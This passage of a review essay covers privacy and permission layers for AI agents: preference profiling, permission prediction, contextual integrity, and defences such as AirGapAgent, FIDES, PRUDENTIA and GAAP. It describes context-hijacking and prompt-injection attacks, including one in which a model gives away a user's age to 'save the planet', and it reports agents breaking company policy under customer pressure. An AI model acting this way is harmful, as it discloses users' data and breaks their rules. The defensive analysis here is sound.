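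In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) tried out the first stage on 317 students with an average age of about 20. The questionnaire measured two ethical positions: idealism, the view that one should never intentionally harm others, and relativism, the view that what is ethical varies with the situation and the society. It also measured four personality traits (honesty/humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and normativism, a worldview that bases value on external norms such as law and order. The students also rated how often they did certain things online, such as using a friend's photo without permission, using unlicensed software, or reading a site's privacy policy before registering.

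A clustering method grouped students with similar scores on the seven traits into two profiles, which the researchers named "virtuous" (210 students) and "opportunist" (107). The table shows each group's average for the online behaviours, in standard deviations above or below the average for all students. The last column, calculated from the study's test statistics, gives the share of the differences between students that the profile accounts for.

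| Self-reported behaviour | Virtuous | Opportunist | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating other people's privacy | −0.20 | 0.39 | about 8% |
| Infringing copyright | −0.21 | 0.41 | about 9% |
| Being careful with one's own data | 0.10 | −0.20 | about 2% |

The groups differ, but a student's group is a poor predictor of what that student does. The profile is weakest at predicting caution, the behaviour that matters most to a layer guarding the user's own data. The study also reports that 98.7% of students were "correctly classified". This figure measures how well a statistical model could sort students back into the two groups that the researchers had already formed from their trait scores, not how accurately the profile predicts behaviour.

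Alfieri and colleagues also tried four profiles, which they called "legalist", "sensible", "virtuous" and "opportunist", to match a theory that divides people into four moral types. The first three did not differ in how often they violated other people's privacy, so the finer division added little there.

Predicting some of these behaviours is also of limited use to an exoskeleton. Copyright infringement is a matter of hard ethics, so a layer that correctly predicted that its user would pirate software still could not help them do it. Predicting choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to let an app know their location, would be more useful.

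### From personality to scenarios

A year later, the project changed its method. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) say in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* that the main reason was the first questionnaire's poor predictive power. They had concluded that labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" were neither necessary nor sufficient to determine what a person would do in specific circumstances. They also thought that using these labels meant judging users, when the exoskeleton was supposed to respect their preferences, whatever these were.

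Their new survey describes 13 everyday situations, most of them offline. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down just as the respondent is about to leave, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Respondents answer yes or no to whether they would stop and help, then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four considerations influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences, and respect for the law.

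In a pilot, 88 people completed the survey, taking 26 minutes on average. The researchers checked whether each situation brought out the consideration they had designed it to test, and the results were mixed. Seventy-six people would not take ripe fruit from an unattended private park. They gave respect for the law an average weight of 4.04, but gave personal experience almost as much, 4.01. In another situation, 14 people would not tell an acquaintance about a lie that was damaging the acquaintance's good name. The researchers attributed this mainly to the respondents' concern about the consequences for themselves, which averaged 4.36, but personal experience averaged slightly more, 4.43.

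Alfieri and colleagues acknowledge that personal experience scores highly nearly everywhere and therefore reveals little. They planned to replace it with two questions, one about satisfaction with one's own choice and one about how the choice looks to others. The pilot did not compare participants' answers with their later behaviour, so it's unclear whether the new survey predicts behaviour any better than the old one.

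*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to turn such answers into something software can apply. In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency that shows itself under the right conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a profile could record that a person tends to help when a stranger is struggling, instead of calling them "virtuous". Each survey scenario acts as a trigger, and the person's answer shows which disposition it sets off.

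The post office scenario tests how much people care about the consequences for others. Before the software records a disposition, it has to check that a person's answer fits the reason they gave. Donati and colleagues give four examples:

| Does the person help the clerk? | Weight given to consequences for others | Do the answer and the reason fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | Yes |
| No | 1 | Yes |
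| Yes | 1 | No |
| No | 4 | No |

The software would learn from the first two people and ignore the other two. That seems too strict for the person in the last row, who may have thought hard about everyone in the queue and still left because their child was waiting outside a school. A person torn between two duties gives this kind of answer, and the software would leave it out of the profile.

Once the software has recorded a disposition, it applies that disposition to every scenario that tests the same considerations. A scenario can test any combination of the four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 categories. This would let the exoskeleton handle new situations, but 16 categories are very few for all the moral choices a person makes. For example, helping the clerk and telling a buyer that one of the keyboard's keys sticks both test concern for others, but someone who would happily help the clerk for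 ten minutes might not mention the key.

Donati and colleagues assume that the consistency check exists, calling it an "oracle", but have not built it. One difficulty is that the software must determine which answer to a question is the considerate one, such as "yes" to helping a clerk or "no" to stealing fruit.

### Recommendations from like-minded users

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got further with a narrower problem, which was how to help people decide which smartphone apps may see their location, contacts or photos. On a poster for *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues estimate that an average user, with 50 or more apps, may have to configure at least 100 permissions. They also argue that no default settings would suit everyone, because privacy preferences differ so much.

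One privacy assistant asks the user a few questions, assigns them to a profile of like-minded users, and recommends settings that fit the profile. It makes further recommendations when the user installs new apps. The profiles come from people's privacy preferences for apps, so they concern the same kind of decision the assistant has to predict. A draft paper, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, describes a field study in which 84 Android users supplied the preferences for the recommendation system, and a later test with 51 others.

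*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 72 participants used the assistant on their own phones. They adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. The researchers then sent them daily "privacy nudges" encouraging them to review their settings. Participants engaged with the nudges but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted on the assistant's advice.

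The 78.7% figure doesn't measure how often the assistant was right, because people may accept a recommendation simply because it is in front of them. The nudges make the result more convincing, since participants had repeated chances to change their minds and rarely did. But participants made each decision themselves, whereas a layer that acts on its own prediction doesn't give the user that chance.

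### Predicting permission decisions with language models

Phone permissions come from a short, fixed list, but an agent may need almost any kind of data, from a passport number to a child's name. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that older prediction systems would need retraining for each new type of data. A language model can guess about types it has no examples of.

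Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions about tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they chose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it.

The prediction system combines two methods. The first is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It finds people whose past decisions were similar to the user's and predicts that the user will agree with them again. The second uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to predict whether the user would share the data and to rate its confidence in the prediction. The model's instructions contain the user's earlier decisions, the confident recommendations from the first method, and a description of the user that includes their age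 range, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy.

| What the system knew about the user's past decisions | Share of requests it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 100% | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4 to 16 tasks | 100% | 85.1% |
| Decisions from 4 to 16 tasks, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Users had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that granted every request would have matched their decisions 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the system with no past decisions. But accuracy alone is misleading here, because such a program would have granted every request that users had refused, while the system turned down about 69% of those requests even without past decisions.

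Wu and colleagues needed clear preferences to predict, so the test also left out answers that applied to one occasion only and kept "always share" and "never share". But for data that the task required, participants chose "always" only about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%. More than half the time, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85.1% therefore applies to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance. The study does not show how well the system would recognise when people wanted to be asked.

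*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) used 14,682 permission decisions from smartphone users and 307 short statements of users' privacy preferences. Language models matched the majority's decision in up to 86% of cases. Giving a model a user's statement brought its decisions closer to that user's, but following the statement strictly could make the outcome less safe, because users tend to grant too many permissions.

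Today's models are far more capable than o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, and may well predict users' decisions better. But part of the error comes from the users, whose decisions do not always follow a pattern.

### Which preference should the layer follow?

People's choices do not always match what they say they want. A user may write that privacy matters a great deal to them and then tap "allow" on almost every prompt. If the layer learns from the taps, it will copy the user's carelessness, but if it learns from the statement, it may withhold information the user would have been glad to share.

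A layer that learns from users' choices could learn to over-share. Wu and colleagues found that 97% of participants at least once shared data that the task didn't need. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, but refused 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't. Much of the over-sharing therefore seems to come from misunderstanding, and a layer could reduce it by telling users which data a task needs before learning from their choices.

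A bolder option is to let the layer steer people towards safer choices, as the models in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* were able to do. This would protect users from some of their own mistakes, but somebody would have to decide what counts as safe, and the layer would then promote that person's values in choices that soft ethics is supposed to leave to the user. Correcting a user's mistake about the facts seems much easier to defend than overriding what they want once they understand the facts.

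The Muse case shows how one misunderstanding could affect other decisions. Robb chose "Allow Always" without realising that it covered his address. A system that learned from this choice might infer that he doesn't mind strangers having his personal details, and share his phone number more readily too.

### Changing contexts and changing minds

A profile also has to carry over across situations, which works better for some people than for others. In Wu and colleagues' study, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment or smart home devices. Only about 32% to 44% were that consistent for shopping, finance and travel, where a mistake could do more damage. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and their smart home, but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. The system predicted this person's decisions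 with 49% accuracy, no better than chance.

The system's accuracy also varied by type of data, from 100% for hobbies and fitness goals to 59.1% for payment details. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusals to share data that the user would have shared, which is safer than sharing data that the user would have withheld.

Preferences also change over time, even when personality doesn't. A person who splits up with a partner may want to cut off that partner's access to their calendar the same evening. Alfieri and colleagues saw it as a strength of the 2022 profiles that personality traits generally stay the same for years, but by 2023 the project wanted to update profiles constantly through the user's interactions with the exoskeleton. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) goes further and treats ethical preferences as requirements that a system must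 handle while it runs, including by negotiating between people who disagree.

A layer that constantly updates may end up learning from its own guesses. EXOSOUL's proxy asks the user to confirm its choices, which users may come to do by reflex. The system would then treat those confirmations as evidence of what the user wants. It could partly avoid this by giving more weight to users' corrections and to decisions they made without a suggestion.

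### Acting on a guess

A wrong recommendation does little harm if the user rejects it, but an agent that acts on a wrong prediction can give the user's data to a stranger or send a message the user would never have written. When Wu and colleagues' system decided every request, about 7% of the permissions it granted were ones the user had refused.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the harm of a wrong decision compares with the nuisance of a question. Granting without asking is better than asking only if q × L is less than c, where q is the probability that the user would have refused, L is the harm to them of a wrong grant, and c is the nuisance of interrupting them. With q at about 7%, a wrong grant must be less than about 14 times as bad as an interruption. That may be true for information such as a user's favourite films, but it is very unlikely to be true for their home address.

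Wu and colleagues propose that the system act only on confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. This raised accuracy to 94.4%, but users still had to decide 74.1% of requests themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers could set different confidence thresholds for different users and areas of life, and leave out the types of data on which people disagree most. They also want users to be able to revoke a permission.

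Designers could also let the layer use its predictions to refuse or to ask the user, but never to grant something the user had not approved. A wrong guess then could not disclose anything new, though it could still lose the user a sale or a booking. The layer would also save the user fewer interruptions than if it could grant requests based on its predictions.

### The profile as sensitive data

The layer's record of what its user considers right is very revealing. EXOSOUL's first questionnaire included questions about whether people tend to manipulate others and whether they want others to admire them. Three more questions came from a scale of political values. An employer or insurer might pay for a list of "opportunists", and a fraudster could look for people who give in when someone asks for help. European data protection law gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions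 or philosophical beliefs, so a company would need strong grounds to keep such profiles.

A record of permission decisions is less intimate than a personality test, but it still shows what a person prefers to hide. Collaborative filtering also needs many people's decisions, and Wu and colleagues' prototype relied on an outside company's language model. They suggest running a finished assistant in an isolated environment or on secure hardware, but they did not build this.

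The simplest protection is to collect less data. Carnegie Mellon's assistant worked with users' privacy preferences for apps and didn't require data on personality traits such as narcissism. Designers could also keep the profile on the user's own device, use a small language model to read it there, and let the user inspect and delete its contents. A system can learn from many people's devices without gathering their raw decisions in one place, though this makes it more complicated.

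Even a profile that never leaves the device can leak through the layer's behaviour. A shop's software could send a user's agent a hundred slightly different requests and work out from the refusals what the user will tolerate. The layer could limit how many requests it answers from one sender and give the same brief refusal whatever the reason.

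## How does the layer decide what personal information an agent may share?

The layer needs to know which situations a user's preferences apply to, as well as the preferences themselves. A seller who is happy for buyers to come to their home still doesn't want the agent to send the address to everyone who asks whether an item is available. Much of the research on this problem starts from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory describes when a disclosure is appropriate but not how software should enforce that. Some designers withhold data from the agent before it starts work, while others attach labels to the data and check where the labels end up.

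### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum argued that privacy is about the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy, as *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) puts it. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. According to *Capable but Careless* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, a violation occurs when sharing information breaks the norms of the context it came from, so sending sensitive text is not a violation in itself. The norms cover who may receive the information, in what form and for what purpose.

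Five parameters describe a flow:

- **Sender.** The person or system that passes the information on.
- **Recipient.** Whoever receives it.
- **Subject.** The person the information is about, who may be neither the sender nor the recipient.
- **Type of information.** For example, a diagnosis or a home address.
- **Condition of transfer.** The terms of the flow, such as the subject's consent or a promise of confidentiality. Nissenbaum calls this the transmission principle.

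In 2006, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed the theory in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later. Each norm combines people's roles, such as "doctor" or "buyer", with a type of information and a condition. A positive norm permits a flow if its condition holds, and a negative norm forbids a flow unless its condition holds. A flow is appropriate if at least one positive norm permits it and no negative norm forbids it.

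For a private sale, a positive norm could allow the agent to send a buyer the seller's home address if they have agreed on a price and the seller has since confirmed the buyer's visit. A negative norm could forbid sending the address to anyone the seller has blocked. If the seller confirmed a buyer's visit and then blocked the buyer, the agent would have to withhold the address, because sending it would satisfy the first norm but violate the second. The agent would also have to withhold it from a courier, because neither norm gives permission to send it to one.

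### The home address at three moments

Four of the five parameters barely change during the keyboard sale. The sender is the agent, the recipient is the same person throughout, the subject is the seller, and the information is the seller's home address. What changes is the recipient's role and whether the condition holds:

| Moment | Recipient's role | Has the seller confirmed the visit? | What the agent may send |
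|---|---|---|---|
| First enquiry | A stranger asking about a keyboard | No | The neighbourhood |
| Agreed price | A buyer | No | The neighbourhood, and a note that the seller will confirm a time |
| Confirmed pickup | An expected visitor | Yes | The full address |

A single "allow" or "deny" permission for the home address cannot express this. "Allow" would give the address to a stranger at the first enquiry, while "deny" would withhold it even when the buyer needs to know where to go. Separate permissions for each recipient would protect the address from other buyers, but they could not distinguish between the three moments, because the buyer is the same person in each. Robb's "Allow Always" setting in Muse was cruder than either, since it covered a kind of message regardless of its contents.

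The last column of the table also reflects only one seller's norm. Somebody who repairs keyboards in a shop would want the agent to give out the address at once. Michael and Roesner (2026) make the same point about passports in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. A provider might block an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel agency, and it would fail to protect someone who never wants the agent to share passport details. The works they cite on how permissions depend on the user and context include *Open and emergent problems in agentic privacy and security*, a 2026 Google report that Nissenbaum co-wrote.

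A layer can't enforce some conditions. It can check that the seller has confirmed a visit, but it can't stop the buyer from passing the address on afterwards. To check a condition, it needs evidence that a buyer can't easily fake, such as a tap by the seller in the layer's own interface.

### Keeping data from the agent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer based on the principle that a model can't disclose information it has never received. The layer is meant to counter an attack called context hijacking. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table, and the restaurant's side claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals its user's age. In one run, the model concluded that giving the age was a small sacrifice to save the planet.

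Training agents to resist this attack is difficult because they sometimes need to share personal data, whereas a model can refuse to give anyone the recipe for a bomb. An agent should disclose medical details when it books a doctor's appointment, for example, so an attacker only has to make another request look equally legitimate.

AirGapAgent therefore uses two models. The first, called the minimiser, receives the user's task and data but nothing from the outside party. For each type of data, it gives a reason why that type is or isn't appropriate for the task, and then it produces a reduced set. The second model talks to the outside party and has access only to that set. If the outside party asks for anything else, the second model can pass the request to the user, who decides whether to release that item. An attacker can still fool the second model, but can get only what the minimiser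 has already approved.

To test the design, Bagdasarian and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra model to generate profiles of 20 fictional people, each with 26 pieces of personal information. The agents worked on eight tasks, such as answering a recruiter or asking for film recommendations. The researchers also used Gemini Ultra to label which information was appropriate for each task, and they checked the labels. The table shows results for multiple-choice questions on an easier subset of the data.

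| Model and design | Private data protected, ordinary questions | Private data protected, context hijacking | Appropriate questions answered correctly, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, one model with all the data | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4, one model with all the data | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

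The separation clearly helped, but it lowered Gemini Ultra's share of useful answers by about ten percentage points. Gemini Ultra had an advantage here because it had also produced the answer key. When the agent had to answer in its own words on the full dataset, its protection under attack fell to about 84%.

The minimiser also depends heavily on how fully the user describes the task. With a full description, AirGapAgent protected 96.8% of private data against ordinary questions. Protection fell to 68.6% when the minimiser received only a broad heading such as "recommend" instead of "talk to a movie recommendation agent". Many people give instructions closer to the broad heading.

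These models are now old, but agents built on better ones still need protection. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) tried seven prompt injections on an unprotected agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and each succeeded on at least some tasks.

The experiment can't show how well AirGapAgent would handle the keyboard sale, because the answer key marked the home address as inappropriate in all eight tasks. The minimiser decides once, before any buyer has written. If it included the address because the sale would probably end in a pickup, every buyer could try to talk the agent into revealing it. If it left the address out, the agent would have to ask the seller at the time of pickup. That works well for this sale, since the norm requires the seller's confirmation anyway, but confirming twenty such items in one task would be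 more tiresome.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, a computer security technique from the 1970s, lets the agent work with private data but tracks where the data go. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything the software produces from it inherits that label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to language-model agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

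One kind of label lists the people who may read something. If the agent combines x and y into a new text z, the people who may read z are those who may read both:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the seller, their partner and the buyer may all read the keyboard listing, but only the seller and their partner may read a note with the home address. The agent drafts a reply using both:

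{seller, partner, buyer} ∩ {seller, partner} = {seller, partner}

Before the agent sends the reply, the layer compares the reply's label with the recipient. The buyer is not in the set, so a confidentiality policy blocks the reply. The agent's wording doesn't affect the check. Even "the grey tower opposite the station, buzzer 14" carries the note's label if the model wrote it after reading the note.

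The drawback, which computer scientists call overtainting, is that a harmless reply carries the same label. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so once the model has read the address, FIDES has to assume that everything the model writes might contain the address. The agent then couldn't send the buyer even "Yes, it's still available."

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the model that plans the agent's actions. The planner receives a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the data. It can also query a second, isolated model about the hidden text. The designer can restrict the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no, which leaves little room for private data or an attacker's instructions. For example, the planner could check whether an email contains a meeting request without reading it.

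A second kind of label records whether data come from a trusted source. The user's request counts as trusted and a buyer's message as untrusted. FIDES's main defence against prompt injection is that it can stop the planner from taking consequential actions, such as making a payment, after the planner has read something untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o and faced no attacks.

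| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In a separate test with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against any design with them. The checks greatly reduced the number of completed tasks, though some of the failures were intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Other failures occurred because the model used placeholders poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

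The zero is good evidence about prompt injection but provides little evidence about privacy norms. AgentDojo didn't specify who should be able to read what, so Costa and colleagues inferred it. They counted an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

FIDES tracks the contents of messages but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, a gap its designers acknowledge. If the agent answered buyers only when the calendar showed the seller at home, a buyer could learn something about the seller's movements from whether a reply came, even if no reply contained anything from the calendar. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially stop the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read private data.

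### Asking the user less often

When a check fails, an agent can ask the user for approval instead of abandoning the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that studies of these systems should count approvals as well as completed tasks. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that won't trigger a check. Before revealing a hidden text, the planner has to explain why it needs to and which actions it expects to take afterwards.

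PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a source instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trusted once, whereas separate approvals would take ten interruptions. Here are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

| Design | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals in completed tasks |
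|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The improvement depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%. The approvals were also hypothetical, since Kolluri and colleagues assumed the user would say yes and counted how often the agent would have had to ask in tasks it completed.

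PRUDENTIA lets an agent send a message if every recipient may read its contents, or if the agent decided to send it without any influence from untrusted text. The designers treat disclosures in the second case as intentional, which stops attackers but can let an honest mistake through. For example, if a planner had hidden the buyer's messages behind placeholders and took "sell my keyboard" as permission to send the address, the message would pass the check. Kolluri and colleagues say that their guarantees cover attacks, not a model's misunderstandings.

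PRUDENTIA also doesn't let users lower the confidentiality of a piece of data in general. The reason given is that whether it is appropriate to release private information often depends on the situation, so it is better to ask the user about each action. This resembles Nissenbaum's view. PRUDENTIA therefore has no general way to release the home address at the right moment, and the user decides on any release that fails its check.

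### Remembering permissions and disclosures

Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, prompts the user about specific pieces of data and stores the answers. It requires fewer assumptions than FIDES or PRUDENTIA, which both trust the planner. GAAP protects private data even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, and it treats the company that runs the model as an outside party that needs permission.

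In GAAP, the user keeps private data in a database and refers to each item by name, for example by asking the agent to check in for a flight "using my date of birth". The model receives only the name. It writes a plan in a simple programming language, and ordinary code carries out the plan, fills in the values and tracks which results depend on which data. Before each call to an outside service, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that party to receive each item the call would disclose. If there is no record, it pauses and prompts the user, who can allow or refuse the disclosure permanently, or allow it once.

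GAAP also records every disclosure, which matters because data the agent has shared can later return to it. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number during check-in. A day later, the user asks it to email the booking confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, which the user may not realise. GAAP therefore checks its record and asks the user about the passport number before sending anything.

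Unlike FIDES, GAAP also tracks choices that depend on private data. If a plan includes the step "if the user is over 65, request the discount", the request carries the label of the user's age, even if the age doesn't appear in it.

On Stanley and colleagues' own set of 20 tasks, none of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. Five succeeded on some tasks when a guard model checked each action, and five succeeded against Conseca, which has an isolated model write a policy for each task.

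GAAP completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent, but it was much slower and more expensive. It completed two fewer of the 20 tasks, did about as well on AgentDojo, and did 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to adapt to unexpected events. One shopping task failed because the plan didn't allow a second checkout attempt, which the shop required along with a one-time code. Running AgentDojo and AgentDyn cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 without it, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. For these two benchmarks, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't account for tasks that a refusal would have stopped.

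Across 100 tasks, many of them variations on one another, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task. Without saved answers to earlier questions, it would have asked 3.8. Conseca asked only 0.2, partly because it often classified a disclosure as safe without asking the user.

In the keyboard sale, GAAP would have improved on Muse's permission by prompting the user about the address itself. It could also have limited the user's answer to one buyer, but only if someone had described Marketplace to it as a service that passes messages to individual people. Otherwise, GAAP might have treated Marketplace as a single recipient, and one "allow" would have covered every buyer.

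But each permission GAAP stores still only allows or denies sharing one item with one party. If the agent tried to send the address at the first enquiry and the seller refused, GAAP would store the refusal and block the address at pickup too, unless the seller remembered to change the permission. If the seller permanently allowed sharing the address, the agent could send it before anyone had arranged a visit. The "just once" option works well only if the question comes at the right moment.

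A designer could add a condition to each permission, so that "allow this buyer" takes effect only after the seller has confirmed the visit. FIDES's trust labels would let the layer accept a confirmation from the seller and ignore the same words in a buyer's message. Ordinary code could check such a rule, but somebody would still have to write one for addresses, another for medical records, and so on.

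### Inferred facts and missing norms

All these systems control the data that leave the agent, but recipients can infer more from what they receive. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address in the form firstname.lastname can reveal a person's name and suggest their gender or ethnicity. Their minimiser withheld gender in 73% of the cases where it should have, yet under attack the agent declined to answer open questions about gender only 39% of the time. That measure counts any answer as a failure, even a wrong one, so the true leak rate was probably lower. Still, both the agent and the recipient could guess gender from the remaining data.

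Labels help with some inferences but not all. If an agent infers from a user's shopping that she is pregnant, the inference inherits the labels of the receipts. But she may be willing to show each receipt to her partner or a budgeting app without wanting either to know about the pregnancy. The inherited label is too weak because the pregnancy is more sensitive than any of the receipts. Several harmless disclosures can also reveal something sensitive when combined. A buyer who knows the neighbourhood and has a photo of the keyboard beside a window may be able to find the building. GAAP's record of disclosures would be a natural place to look for such combinations, but Stanley and colleagues use it only to track data that come back.

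Norms can also be missing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance, because an agent can work in many contexts at once and turn a single instruction into actions on several services. For example, when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, no settled custom determines whether the buyer's agent may keep the address for next time. The paper reports that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity. Barth and colleagues' logic forbids any flow without a positive norm, which is safe but would stop an agent whenever it met something new.

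*Contextual Agent Security* (2025), the paper that introduced Conseca, argues that security systems have to adapt to contexts that nobody can encode by hand. A model can write norms for these contexts as needed, but it may write bad ones. In the AirGapAgent study, Gemini Ultra classified an applicant's holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview, on the grounds that employers need certainty when scheduling shifts. Many applicants would disagree with that judgment, although some employers would accept it. Bagdasarian and colleagues treat defining privacy norms as an open problem and gave the agent short instructions instead.

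The subject of the information often has no say either. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that people who don't use Muse cannot opt out of its memory. Contextual integrity distinguishes the subject from the sender, so it can at least express a norm that requires a friend's consent. GAAP prompts only its own user, even when the information is a friend's address.

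## How are the actions of language-model agents checked before they take effect?

Controlling which data leave an agent prevents only some problems. An agent can also accept too low a price, cancel the wrong booking, or tell a buyer that the seller is at home. The easiest way to limit all kinds of actions is to tell the agent the rules, as Robb did after the sale when he told Muse to check with him before agreeing to a pickup.

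### Why instructions are not enforcement

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well models follow their instructions as a conversation gets longer. In each of 4,416 simulated conversations, one of 12 models investigated a fault in a web service using mock tools. On the second turn, the model read a file with eight rules. Three required something in every response, such as the incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a set point between turn 5 and turn 25, the model had to write a long incident report, and a simple text search checked the report against all eight rules.

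The table shows how often Mistral Large 3, the study's main example, followed four of the rules. Each figure comes from 30 conversations.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
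| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The evidence for Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while positive duties persist comes mainly from one rule, a ban on bullet points, in three models. For the other eight models, the study recorded only whether any rule failed. Mistral's compliance fell steeply for the bullet-point ban, less for the ban on code blocks and hardly at all for the ban on the first person. Qwen 3.5 often failed at a positive duty, as it included the required tag at the end of its report less than half the time, even at turn 5. Google's Gemma 4 followed nearly every rule throughout.

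One explanation Gamage considers is that a model copies its own earlier responses. Each response with an incident number would then give it an example to follow, while obeying a prohibition would leave it nothing to copy and a single lapse would set a bad example. The amount of text in the conversation also matters. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools reduced Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 60% to 10%, and an agent that works with many services needs many such descriptions. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at intervals, which adds little overhead but still relies on the model to obey them.

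A rule against giving out an address may not decay at the same rate as a rule about formatting, and Gamage calls this question untested. The study does show that seeing an agent follow one rule is weak evidence that it follows another rule the user can't observe. A seller who sees the agent sign every message correctly can't conclude that it is also withholding the address.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tested rules with higher stakes, using agents that handled simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agents' instructions contained the company's policy, such as a requirement to identify a customer before opening an order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 followed the policy in 92% to 93% of ordinary shop tasks but only 70% to 71% of airline tasks. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer pressed for something the policy prohibited,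 and Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 24% of them. In one case it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which the instructions prohibited. Today's models may well do better, but an instruction still cannot stop an action once the model has chosen it.

### From a user's wish to a blocked action

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let users set limits on their own agents. Their taxonomy follows a limit through three stages:

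- **Specification.** The user may say nothing, write in ordinary language, attach security labels, pick from fixed options such as "always" and "never", fill in structured rules, or write a program.
- **Derivation.** The system turns this into an internal policy. A model may predict the policy from the user's request or translate the user's words into rules. Ordinary code may do the translation instead, or the system may use the user's choice exactly as it stands.
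- **Enforcement.** Something has to detect violations. This may be a guard model, code that a model wrote for the purpose, ordinary code without AI, or the user, who judges each action as it comes up. Some systems have no mechanism at all and rely on the agent's cooperation.

Here is how the taxonomy classifies three systems from the previous section and three others:

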